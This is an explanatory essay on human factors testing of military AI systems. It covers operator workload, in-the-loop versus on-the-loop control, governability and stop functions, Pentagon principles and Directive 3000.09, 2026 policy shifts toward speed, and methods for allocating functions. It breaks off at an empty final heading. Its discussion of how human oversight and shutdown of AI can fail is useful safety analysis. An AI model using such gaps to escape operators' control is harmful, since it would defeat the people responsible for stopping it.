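# Human factors assessment of military AI systems: function allocation, usability and governability

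## What operator testing of military AI involves

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Specialists in the field assess whether the operators of a military AI system can make it do what they intend, notice when it goes wrong, and stop it. In the United States, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the researchers who advise it do this work.

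An AI-enabled system is a military system in which an AI component performs at least one function. Examples in the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a report that a committee of outside experts wrote for the US Air Force, include software that tracks vehicles, detects cyberattacks or plans flight routes, and weapons that act without human intervention. An operator is anyone who directs or supervises such a system or acts on its output, such as an analyst who works through a machine-sorted list of threats.

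In an invented example, a drone films a stretch of road, and software called the target-proposal tool examines the video. The tool draws a box around each vehicle it classifies as a rocket launcher and sends the image, with a map position and a confidence score, to a duty officer in a command post. The officer approves or rejects each proposal, and approved proposals go to the staff who plan strikes.

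### Why model accuracy is not enough

The tool's software has its own scores. Suppose developers run it on stored video and it proposes 100 vehicles as launchers, of which 90 are. Its precision, the share of its proposals that are correct, is 90%. If the video contained 120 launchers, its recall, the share of launchers it found, is 75%. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for independent testing of AI-enabled systems, provides for such measurements, including on a separate dataset that the testers withhold from the developers.

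Neither figure measures the officer's performance. Ten of the 100 proposals are wrong. An officer who catches eight of them passes two mistakes to the strike planners, while a tired officer who approves everything passes on all ten, even though the software's precision is the same. The 30 launchers the software missed are in one respect harder to deal with, because the software doesn't mark them on the screen. The officer can find them only by watching the raw video, which the software is meant to make unnecessary.

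The manual has a separate heading for human-machine integration, under which testers look at the tasks that people and software are supposed to carry out together and what might prevent success. They also assess usability, how often the whole system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended, and how quickly it responds. The National Academies committee said that a human-AI system is as good as the performance of the people using it. One basic measure of success is whether the combination does better than the person alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the system. For the target-proposal tool, that means comparing an officer using the tool against an officer using plain video, and against the tool's unfiltered list.

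The test is demanding. The committee conceded that such measures are hard to devise, and that early AI models often perform worse than the systems they are supposed to replace.

### Human systems integration and the people who do it

Human systems integration is the engineering practice of designing and testing technology together with the people, training and procedures it depends on. According to the National Academies committee, the US Air Force came to it partly because investigators traced performance problems during the Vietnam War to poor cockpit design, which led to decades of attention to the fit between aircraft and crew. Long testing and use then taught crews how their equipment failed, how to recognize a failure and what to do about it. Crews came to trust their aircraft because of this knowledge, but AI-enabled systems arrive without the history of testing and use that produced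 it.

Military AI systems also tend to be added to older systems. The committee learned from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to imagery, that adding an AI component to an existing system improves it for a while, but the gains then level off because the rest of the system still reflects the way people worked before. The committee wanted a larger redesign than the one that followed the Vietnam War.

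Several groups with different interests share the work. Engineers in the programme office, which manages a system's development and purchase, test designs as they go and have a schedule to keep. Human factors researchers study operators more generally. The Air Force's main group is the 711th Human Performance Wing, whose subjects include cognition, training and systems integration. Independent test offices judge whether a unit could fight with the system. Each military department designates an operational test agency for this, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the 2024 manual, oversees the most important programmes.

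In 2023 a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for devising and assessing measures of human systems integration. The committee was also concerned about a tendency to pay more attention to a technology's maturity than to its fitness for human use. Engineers rate maturity on a nine-level technology readiness scale, and a parallel human readiness scale covers fitness for use. Earlier military systems with poor human readiness survived because crews worked hard to compensate. The committee doubted that crews could keep doing this with AI-enabled systems, which depend on continuous interaction with their users.

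### The operator's side of the system

Three terms describe the condition of the person at the console. Workload is the demand that current tasks make on the person, relative to the mental, physical and time resources that the person has. The same ten proposals an hour are a light load for a duty officer with nothing else to do and a heavy one for an officer who is also answering two radios. (The Department of Defense manual uses the word for how much work the system can handle, which is a different quantity, and a test report that mixes the two can mislead.)

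Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The officer may perceive the box around the vehicle without understanding that the road is now an evacuation route.

A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the system behaves, used to predict what it will do. An officer who has learned that the tool confuses launchers with timber lorries at dusk will check its identifications more carefully then. Without such a model, the officer has only the confidence score and cannot tell when to discount it.

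It also matters whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop. An operator in the loop must approve each action before it happens. An operator on the loop supervises a system that acts unless the operator intervenes. The target-proposal tool keeps the duty officer in the loop. If the rule changed so that any proposal went forward after 30 seconds unless the officer objected, the officer would be on the loop, even with the same screen and software. A strike that would have been delayed under the original rule because the officer was overloaded or away from the desk would then go ahead.

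### Why more autonomy can demand more of the operator

Function allocation is the assignment of each task in a mission to people, software or both. Giving a task to software does not always make the operator's job easier. A 2024 Pentagon framework for testing how people work with AI-enabled systems illustrates this with a minesweeper.

When an operator steers the vessel by remote control, a bad heading does little harm because the operator sees the vessel drift and corrects it, many times an hour. When the software steers, chooses the search pattern and decides when an area is clear, the operator gives one instruction at the start about where to sweep and what to look for, and may have no good opportunity to change it until the vessel returns. If one corner of the search area is wrong, the vessel will carry out the sweep properly but in the wrong water, and other ships may later sail through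 a channel that their captains believe is safe.

The operator of the autonomous vessel probably does less work in total than the operator of the remote-controlled one, but has fewer chances to correct a bad input. The first instruction therefore matters more, and the operator needs a better understanding of what the vessel will do with it. Testers would watch the steering on the remote-controlled vessel, but on the autonomous one they should focus on the planning screen, to find out whether an operator who has typed a wrong coordinate notices before launch.

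The National Academies committee expected the division of tasks between people and machines to keep changing after a system enters service, as people grow more confident in the machine and hand over more to it. A duty officer who studied every proposal in the first week may only glance at them by the tenth. The system in use then differs somewhat from the one the testers examined, even though the software and rules are the same.

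### Usability, governability and responsibility

Usability is the fitness of a tool for a task. It has two parts: utility, which means that the tool has the functions the task requires, and ease of use, which means that people can easily make it do what they intend. The 2024 framework illustrates the difference with a console for sending missile warnings. A console with no test function lacks utility, because its crew cannot rehearse a warning without issuing a real one. A console with poorly labeled test and live buttons side by side has the function but lacks ease of use, because a crew member who means to run a drill may send the public a real warning.

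The first console needs a new function, while the second needs better labels. A tester can find a missing function at a desk by comparing the console with a list of the crew's tasks. Confusing buttons are easier to miss on paper, especially for the engineer who placed them, and tend to show up when someone unfamiliar with the layout has to use it in a hurry. The Department of Defense manual describes usability in terms of user experience, interfaces and user-friendliness, which mostly concern ease of use. Utility falls under its separate item on tasks.

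Policy adds two requirements, governability and responsibility, which are among the five ethical principles that the manual tells operational testers to evaluate. Governability requires that a system fulfil its intended functions, and that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate the system. Responsibility requires that people exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for how they use AI. Both depend on usability. If the duty officer cannot find the stop function in time, the tool is not governable in practice. An officer who has four seconds for each proposal is poorly placed to exercise judgement, regardless of who is answerable for the result under the regulations.

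### Developmental and operational testing

American military testers traditionally work in two stages. In developmental testing, which takes place during design, engineers check components, software and the assembled system against technical specifications and the contract, and fix the faults they find. In operational testing, which comes afterwards, representative personnel use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat to determine whether it can accomplish its mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes these stages as separate for aircraft. An aircraft had to pass developmental testing before it entered operational testing, and went back to developmental testing if it failed the operational stage.

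The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, places human systems integration and calibrated trust in the first stage to avoid costly rework. Calibrated trust is reliance on a system that matches how well it performs in the conditions at hand. If typical users are not involved until the second stage, problems with the operator's side of the system appear when the design is nearly finished and changes are expensive.

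AI also strains the two-stage scheme because the model keeps changing in service. Conditions in the field differ from the training data, so developers continue to collect new examples, retrain the model and send out new versions for as long as the system is in use. The National Academies committee concluded that processes with a clear line between the stages, which had served the Air Force well for 70 years, fail when testers apply them to AI. Its argument concerned the software, but retraining also affects the operator. Retraining may correct the target-proposal tool's errors with timber lorries and introduce new errors with fuel tankers. The average score would improve, but the officer's mental model would be out of date, and a test of the new version on stored video would not reveal this.

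The Department of Defense manual partly addresses this by requiring operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after fielding. However, as issued in December 2024, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, because test procedures for them were not mature. The manual therefore covers an image classifier like the one in the target-proposal tool, but not a chatbot that summarises the day's proposals for the same officer.

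### What the duty officer must be able to do

In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a National Academies committee, whose study the 711th Human Performance Wing requested, judged that people and AI together will outperform either one alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and exert control in time. The chapter also reports conditions that Boardman and Butcher wrote for a NATO working group on meaningful human control. These overlap with the committee's, but add that the person must have real freedom of choice and that this choice must be able to change what the system does.

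Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teaming". He argues that calling software a teammate gives users false expectations, and that designers should think of powerful tools under human control. The National Academies committee considered his objection but kept the word because it draws attention to coordination between people and software, while denying that it makes them equals in authority. The disagreement makes little difference to the duty officer, since both sides want the person in charge.

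Applied to the target-proposal tool, these conditions mean that the officer must be able to:

- set the search area and the types of target, and check both before the search begins;
- see the original video behind a proposal, including the moments before the software drew its box;
- predict the conditions in which the tool is likely to be wrong, such as poor light or vehicles that were absent from its training data;
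- reject a proposal or put it on hold, and be sure that the strike planners will not act on it meanwhile;
- do all this in the time available, with the other duties that the post involves;
- notice when the tool as a whole has gone wrong, including when it has stopped finding things;
- tell an exercise feed from a live one;
- withdraw an approval given by mistake, as long as there is still time to act on the withdrawal;
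- switch the tool off and carry on without it.

Most of these are easy to turn into test tasks. A tester can plant a false proposal and see whether the officer rejects it, or ask for a shutdown and time it. Noticing that the tool has stopped finding things is much harder to test, because a failed tool and an empty road produce the same blank screen, and an officer who has come to rely on the tool has little reason to check the video.

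## What governability and responsibility rules require, and how testers translate them

If a tester wants the target-proposal tool to let the officer withdraw an approval, the contractor may answer that nobody ordered such a function. The tester then has to find a rule that requires it. In the United States, the obvious sources are the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. Both are short, and neither gives a figure for how fast or how well an operator must do anything, so testers have to set the tasks, times and pass marks themselves. The Pentagon's April 2024 framework gives them a way to do this for the operator's side of a system.

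### The five principles of 2020

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles in a February 2020 memorandum. They apply to every use of AI in the department, combat or non-combat, and require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

"Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology and how developers built it, using data sources, methods and documents that an auditor could check. A "reliable" system needs explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout the system's life.

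Governability covers a system's intended function, the detection of unintended consequences and the ability to shut the system down. A stop control is of little use until someone recognizes that the system is not working as intended. The principle does not specify whether a person or a machine should detect the problem. An alarm that sounds when the target-proposal tool's output falls far below its usual rate might satisfy it, as might a screen on which an attentive officer could see the drop. The screen is cheaper, but an officer who looks away could miss the drop.

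The responsibility principle applies to everyone in the department who develops, deploys or uses AI. A programme manager who accepts a tool that allows an officer four seconds per proposal is therefore exercising judgement under the same principle as the officer who uses it. The principle calls for "appropriate" judgement and care but does not define "appropriate". Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a rule that covers both spare-parts forecasts and air strikes. Because of this vagueness, the department can satisfy the principle on paper while leaving an officer answerable for outcomes the officer can hardly affect, which specialists call authority-responsibility mismatch.

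### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon's controls

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has a narrower scope and more specific requirements. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

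Its central clause requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. For example, a commander might establish that only enemy missiles will be flying in an area for the next hour, and then switch on an automatic air defence battery. On the usual American reading, this commander has exercised the required judgement, although the battery picks its own targets. As with the autonomous minesweeper, most of the judgement comes before the machine starts, so testers need to examine the information the commander had at that point.

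The directive also includes a clause on interfaces, the closest American policy comes to a usability specification for weapons. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

Because that clause says "trained", a tester has to use people with the training that the unit will really get, rather than engineers, who know too much, or passers-by, who know too little. The word also allows a programme to comply either by building a clear screen or by building a confusing one and teaching people to cope with it. Training may look cheaper at the time of purchase, but the unit has to pay for it again whenever a crew member leaves.

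Status feedback can easily leave out what an operator needs to know. A green light may show that the power is on but not that ice has covered the sensor. The natural test is to introduce a fault and see whether the operator notices. The requirement for clear deactivation procedures sets no time limit, so a correct page in a manual might satisfy it. Testers have to work out the limit from the weapon, because the crew of a minesweeper may have hours to call it back, while an air defence crew may have seconds to stop a launch.

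Other clauses affect the operator less directly. A weapon must complete engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The services must establish training and doctrine for these weapons and test them under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

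The directive on weapon systems probably does not cover the target-proposal tool, even though the tool's mistakes can kill people. The tool does not fire weapons. It sends pictures to a duty officer, who sends approvals to a planning staff, who may choose any of several weapons. The 2020 principles apply to the tool, but the interface clause may not.

The directive's categories also depend on the operator's formal role. Many autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. An operator who confirms each target after a two-second glance has presumably "selected" it, so the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous and gets less review, even if the operator contributes almost nothing. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the push to put AI into weapons has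 exposed that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions without starting again. An update would be more useful to testers if it considered what operators manage to do in the time they have.

### NATO and British rules

NATO members agreed on six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO's governability principle is close to the American one but adds appropriate human-machine interaction, so it covers the operator's side from the start. The British Ministry of Defence set mandatory rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which rests on human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Governability is part of the British responsibility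 principle rather than a separate one, since people must have clearly defined means of controlling a system throughout its life. This arrangement seems better than the American one, because it is hard to hold people responsible for a system without asking whether they can control it. The American principles, which the 2024 framework follows, allow a programme to report on responsibility and governability separately.

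### The 2024 framework step by step

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, issued the framework as one of four. According to CDAO (2024), the others cover the AI model and its data, the integration of AI into larger systems, and performance in realistic operations.

The framework on human systems integration divides the operator's work into three phases based on the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of combat decisions as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The framework merges observing with orienting and ties each phase to one of the 2020 principles. It gives testers 13 concepts to examine, spread over the three phases.

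Observing and orienting correspond to traceability. The duty officer sees a box around a vehicle, looks at the underlying video, and works out what is on the road and how the tool reached its conclusion. The relevant concepts, such as situation awareness and the operator's mental model, concern what an operator perceives and understands.

Deciding is paired with responsibility and with the concepts of trust, workload and emergence. The officer now has to accept the proposal, reject it or wait. Too much trust leads the officer to approve proposals without looking at the video, and too little leads the officer to reject good ones. Workload affects how much thought each decision gets. Emergence is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the parts of a system, including its people, work together. For example, two officers on the same shift might each approve doubtful proposals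 because each assumes that the other, or the planning staff, will catch the mistakes, which testing either officer alone would not show.

The framework places function allocation, usability and training quality under governability, which concerns the officer's ability to act on a decision. After deciding to stop a proposal, the officer must make the system stop it. Function allocation determines whether the officer has the authority and means to do so. Usability determines whether the officer can find and work the control, and training determines whether they remember how to do it under pressure.

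The scheme helps testers turn a term in a policy memorandum into something they can measure. A tester who must report on governability can go to the acting phase, choose usability, and time how long operators take to cancel an approval. Without such a scheme, the tester might report only that the system has a stop button.

Programmes do not have to take this route, because the framework is guidance, whereas Directive 3000.09 is binding policy within the department. The CDAO still listed the framework among its testing resources in July 2026.

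### Where the mapping holds

Take the on-the-loop version of the target-proposal tool, with its 30-second limit. The officer can stop a wrong proposal only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to halt ≤ 30 seconds.

Suppose an average officer takes 14 seconds to notice the problem and 8 to decide. The cancel function is two menus down and takes 6 seconds to reach, and the message takes another 5 to get to the planning staff and hold the strike. The total is 33 seconds, so the objection arrives three seconds late.

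The cancel function would work every time an engineer tested it at a desk, and the manual describes it correctly, but the average officer cannot use it before the deadline. If the designers move the function to a button on the main screen, and the time to act drops from 6 seconds to 2, the total falls to 29 seconds and the officer can stop the strike, with no other change to the system. A tester who certified the original version as governable because it had a cancel function would have been wrong, so the framework is right to treat usability as part of governability.

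(The average is also a weak standard. If the average is 29 seconds, many attempts will take longer than 30, so a tester needs to report how often officers miss the deadline as well as the mean.)

### Where the mapping breaks down

After the redesign, noticing and deciding account for 22 of the 29 seconds of delay, and acting accounts for 2. The framework places noticing and deciding under traceability and responsibility, so a tester who looked only at the governability concepts would spend most of the effort on the smallest part of the delay.

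Workload is the clearest case. The framework places it under judgement, but a busy officer also notices later, besides judging worse. With two radios going, the time to notice might rise from 14 seconds to 20. The total becomes 35 seconds and the officer can no longer intervene, although the button is the same and would get the same usability score. Testers therefore need workload results when they report on governability. Responsibility also depends on governability, because function allocation, which the framework places under governability, largely determines whether it is fair to hold the officer responsible.

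The last term in the sum, the time to halt, is not part of the operator's work. If a congested network raises it from 5 seconds to 10, the total is 34 seconds and the strike goes ahead. The officer did everything right and may rate the interface highly, since the screen confirmed the cancellation at once. Only an engineering test of the whole chain, from the button to the planning staff, would find the fault.

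Designers also have to decide what a system does after it receives the stop command, so that it halts safely. A minesweeper that stops dead in a shipping lane becomes a hazard, and an aircraft that loses its software in flight needs somewhere to go. Usability scores don't measure whether designers have handled these situations well.

Detection is similarly limited, because an operator can notice only what reaches the console, and launchers that the tool misses never appear there. Engineers have to provide the remedy, such as a monitor that tracks changes in the incoming video, or an hourly check that the tool still finds the launchers in known images. Human factors testers can then establish whether the operator understands the resulting alarm, but they cannot make up for a missing alarm by improving the screen.

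Observation and traceability are also only loosely linked. Traceability in the 2020 principles concerns understanding the technology and keeping records that an auditor can check. An officer may understand the tool perfectly and still miss that the road has become an evacuation route, which is a failure of situation awareness but not of traceability. Complete records of the training data will satisfy the auditor but do very little to help the officer on a night shift.

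"Equitable" and "reliable" have no phase, partly because CDAO put bias reduction under model testing and reliability under systems integration, which other frameworks in the set cover. Dividing the work among specialists this way is sensible, but the operator still needs the results. An officer cannot have calibrated trust in a tool without knowing how reliable it is in the conditions at hand. If the tool more often wrongly flags the kind of truck that farmers in one region drive, an officer whose trust is right on average will trust it too much in that region. If model testers keep the breakdown by region in their own report, the human factors testers may never learn that they should have tried those cases.

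In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argued that users need to take part throughout a system's life, and that traditional human factors methods need adapting for AI that requires continued monitoring after deployment. In the example above, a software update that changes the wording of an alert could add two seconds to the time to notice. Because the margin is one second, the system would no longer be governable, even though the stop control had not changed.

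The mapping is still useful as a checklist, and it is better than treating governability as a property of the software alone. Testers who use it should report governability for the whole chain, based on all three phases and on engineering tests, not only on the three concepts under "act".

### What changed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on AI strategy in January 2026. The Department of War (2026) strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and names seven projects to set the pace, including one to develop AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to strike execution. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with data-sharing rules, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, can waive requirements that do not come from statute.

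The board cannot waive some operator testing, because federal law bars the largest weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they have completed operational testing, and only Congress can change that. But the law does not prescribe what testers require of an interface. The manual on operational testing of AI, the 2024 framework and Directive 3000.09 are all non-statutory. The strategy does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether Hegseth meant the board's power to extend to it, but the text does not rule this out. The text also does not require the board to publish its waivers.

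In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had issued the test frameworks and oversees the responsible use of AI, under the same Under Secretary as the board. This makes the situation more delicate, because the official in charge of removing barriers also supervises the office that wrote some of them.

Under the strategy, the Department of War also wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying models, which leaves operators little time to learn where each new version fails. The strategy also ties future resources to measures of how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Usage is a poor measure of calibrated trust because an officer who approves every proposal without looking uses the system heavily, and one who has learned when to ignore it may appear reluctant to use it.

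The military's targeting doctrine of April 2026 also foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, which puts those people on the loop. Such doctrine does not amend Directive 3000.09, so a weapon that works this way still needs an understandable interface and clear means of deactivation, and both become more important.

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The new memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought this could signal a major change in policy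 on autonomous warfare.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no update appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without publicising it. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. For now, the 2023 clauses on judgement, interfaces, feedback and deactivation are the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say whether any successor keeps them.

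The White House memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is close to governability. It is broader because corrective action can include more than switching the system off, but weaker because it does not expressly require that the system can be disengaged. The definition also does not mention the operator, so an engineer elsewhere who can read the logs and send a correction the next day might satisfy it.

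A separate provision of the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This may protect the government in a dispute with a vendor, but it also means the military cannot rely on the vendor's engineers to shut down a faulty system remotely on their own initiative. Military personnel must be able to do it themselves, which may make the operator's own controls more important. The memorandum also ordered a training curriculum, due by early October, that covers the limitations of AI as well as its capabilities.

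### Whether the 2020 principles still stand

The January strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" covers a different subject from the 2020 principles. It rejects models with ideological "tuning" and requires contracts to permit any lawful use, but doesn't mention operators' judgement or the ability to stop a system. The strategy also directs the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with it, which could in time mean rewriting the principles.

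The 2020 principles appear to still stand, though alongside a newer instruction with different priorities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles. The report treats the January strategy as the latest document in the same series, after a 2021 memorandum with six tenets for putting the principles into practice and a 2022 plan that divided those tenets into 64 lines of effort.

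It is unclear how much force they have in practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's findings that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026 and that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February. A working council, where different parts of the department could compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

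GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, most of which had taken at least initial steps to follow the Responsible AI tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on four projects reported that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a department instruction.

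The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted, and some were at an early stage, but the two answers are still worrying. Testers generally test against a project's written requirements, so a project whose requirements omit the ability to intervene may never have to demonstrate it. Without monitoring after deployment, the detection that governability depends on is left to whoever is at the console.

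### The case for speed and the case against

The Pentagon bases its argument for speed on competition with rivals. Hegseth holds that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than deploying AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' aims. In the speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described barriers in test and evaluation as operational risks. His point is serious, because a base without a working defence against drones remains in danger while a safety review continues, and the people who might die there in the meantime are left out of the review.

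Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons makes the trade explicit. As ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes it, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and officials may grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The same memorandum does not count delivery of a system as a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions. A human factors specialist could hardly object to that standard. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

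Advocates of speed can also argue that the old process served operators badly. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies largely left out early tester involvement and repeated user feedback, although the rules for software and urgent purchases did somewhat better. The January strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and collecting their feedback within days. The leaders of Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme for adopting autonomous systems, made a similar promise in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They wrote that they would choose which systems to keep based on exercises and combat performance, and would declare nothing ready on paper.

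Critics say the June memorandum removes safeguards. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology focused more on operators, telling Military Times that responsible AI is AI that works in operations. He argued that operators learn from good testing what a system can and cannot do, and that service members have to recognize when they should not leave a decision to a machine. On this view, waiving an operator test saves the programme office time but leaves the unit to discover the system's faults.

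Much of the disagreement is about whether quick feedback from the field can replace controlled tests. It can for some faults. Operators will report a badly placed button on the first day, and a designer who hears from them that week will fix it sooner than one who waits for a formal test. But people cannot report errors they did not notice. An officer who approved a timber lorry as a launcher and never learned the outcome will say the tool works well. Only a planted false proposal would expose that error. Rare failures are even harder to catch, because a unit may use a tool for months before the conditions that cause them occur.

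This suggests that the Pentagon could speed up much usability work without losing much, but should be far more reluctant to waive tests with planted errors, timed interventions and forced shutdowns. These tests need not take long. The counter-drone memorandum's interim approvals could follow this approach, allowing limited use while longer tests continue, provided that testers complete them.

Who judges the results also matters. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would know its operators well and could test quickly, but it would also have an interest in the success of the systems it was judging, which is why operational testers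 are kept separate from programme offices. The provision is only in the Senate committee's bill, and Congress may not adopt it.

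## Analysis before testing: dividing tasks between people and software

A test with planted errors or a timed shutdown needs a working system and a crew to use it. Designers can find some faults much earlier by listing the mission's tasks and whether a person or software performs each one. In its 2024 framework, the Pentagon asks programmes for a document recording this division of tasks, known as function allocation. Specialists have disagreed since 1951 about how to allocate functions well, and most later methods are attempts to correct a fault in an earlier one.

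### Fitts's list

In 1951 the Committee on Aviation Psychology issued a report on air navigation and traffic control, written by ten researchers and edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contains 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. Taken literally, these statements imply that a designer should give each task to whichever does it better.

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reproduces the list. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, calculating,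 and doing many things at once.

The list is quick to apply to the target-proposal tool. The software searches the hours of video because that work is repetitive, and the duty officer approves strike targets because that takes judgement. But the list also assigns pattern perception to people, and recognizing a launcher from above is largely pattern perception, which image classifiers now do well enough for armies to buy them.

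Critics have a more serious objection than the list's age, which is that it describes people in terms borrowed from machines. Once engineers can specify a task exactly, they can usually build something that does it better than a person, so people are left with the tasks nobody could specify. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and rejected the question of who does what. In their view, people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because giving a task to a computer changes what the people around it are good and bad at. An officer who no longer searches video gets worse at spotting launchers in it and must also supervise the software, a new task that the original comparison left out.

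Defenders of the list start with the original report, which critics often seem to cite without having read it. Its authors said they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. They urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown. They expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and they wanted human tasks to be active. Defenders add that the list is simple and gives a definite answer, whereas many of its successors need elaborate calculations for simple tasks or don't tell a designer whether to automate anything. They also think it describes fairly well what engineers do in practice.

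The list has remained influential, although Fitts himself called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading in 1962. In a review that has not been peer-reviewed, Dickerson and colleagues examined 123 works, chosen from 8,729. Few mentioned the list explicitly, but nearly all those that discussed keeping people involved reserved decisions for people and routine work for machines. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the list in the laboratory, using a task in which a person and a robot shared control of position and force.

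That seems too harsh. The list can stop a designer from asking one person to watch 40 video feeds, but it can't show whether a set of assignments, each sensible by itself, adds up to a job that somebody can do.

### Stages and levels of automation

The list also assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels ranging from one extreme to the other. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 5 it acts once the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

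Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The target-proposal tool is highly automated in the first two stages, since the software collects the video and identifies vehicles that look like launchers. The third stage is at level 5 because the officer must approve proposals. Changing the rule so that proposals go forward after 30 seconds moves only this stage to level 6, which a single rating for the whole tool would not show.

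Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each arrangement mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of mistakes. They stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. Researchers have since run many experiments on which levels of automation suit which stages.

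According to Dickerson and colleagues, the literature overwhelmingly favours moderate automation, meaning levels 5 and 6. This advice is too loose for a weapon because it covers the target-proposal tool both before and after the rule change, and only the original rule holds a strike until the officer answers.

Another weakness of the levels is that they describe only the machine's part. A system at a low level may only offer advice, but an officer who is too busy to question that advice may simply follow it. Operators may also override a high-level system all day. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to look at what the person still has to do.

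### Bainbridge's argument

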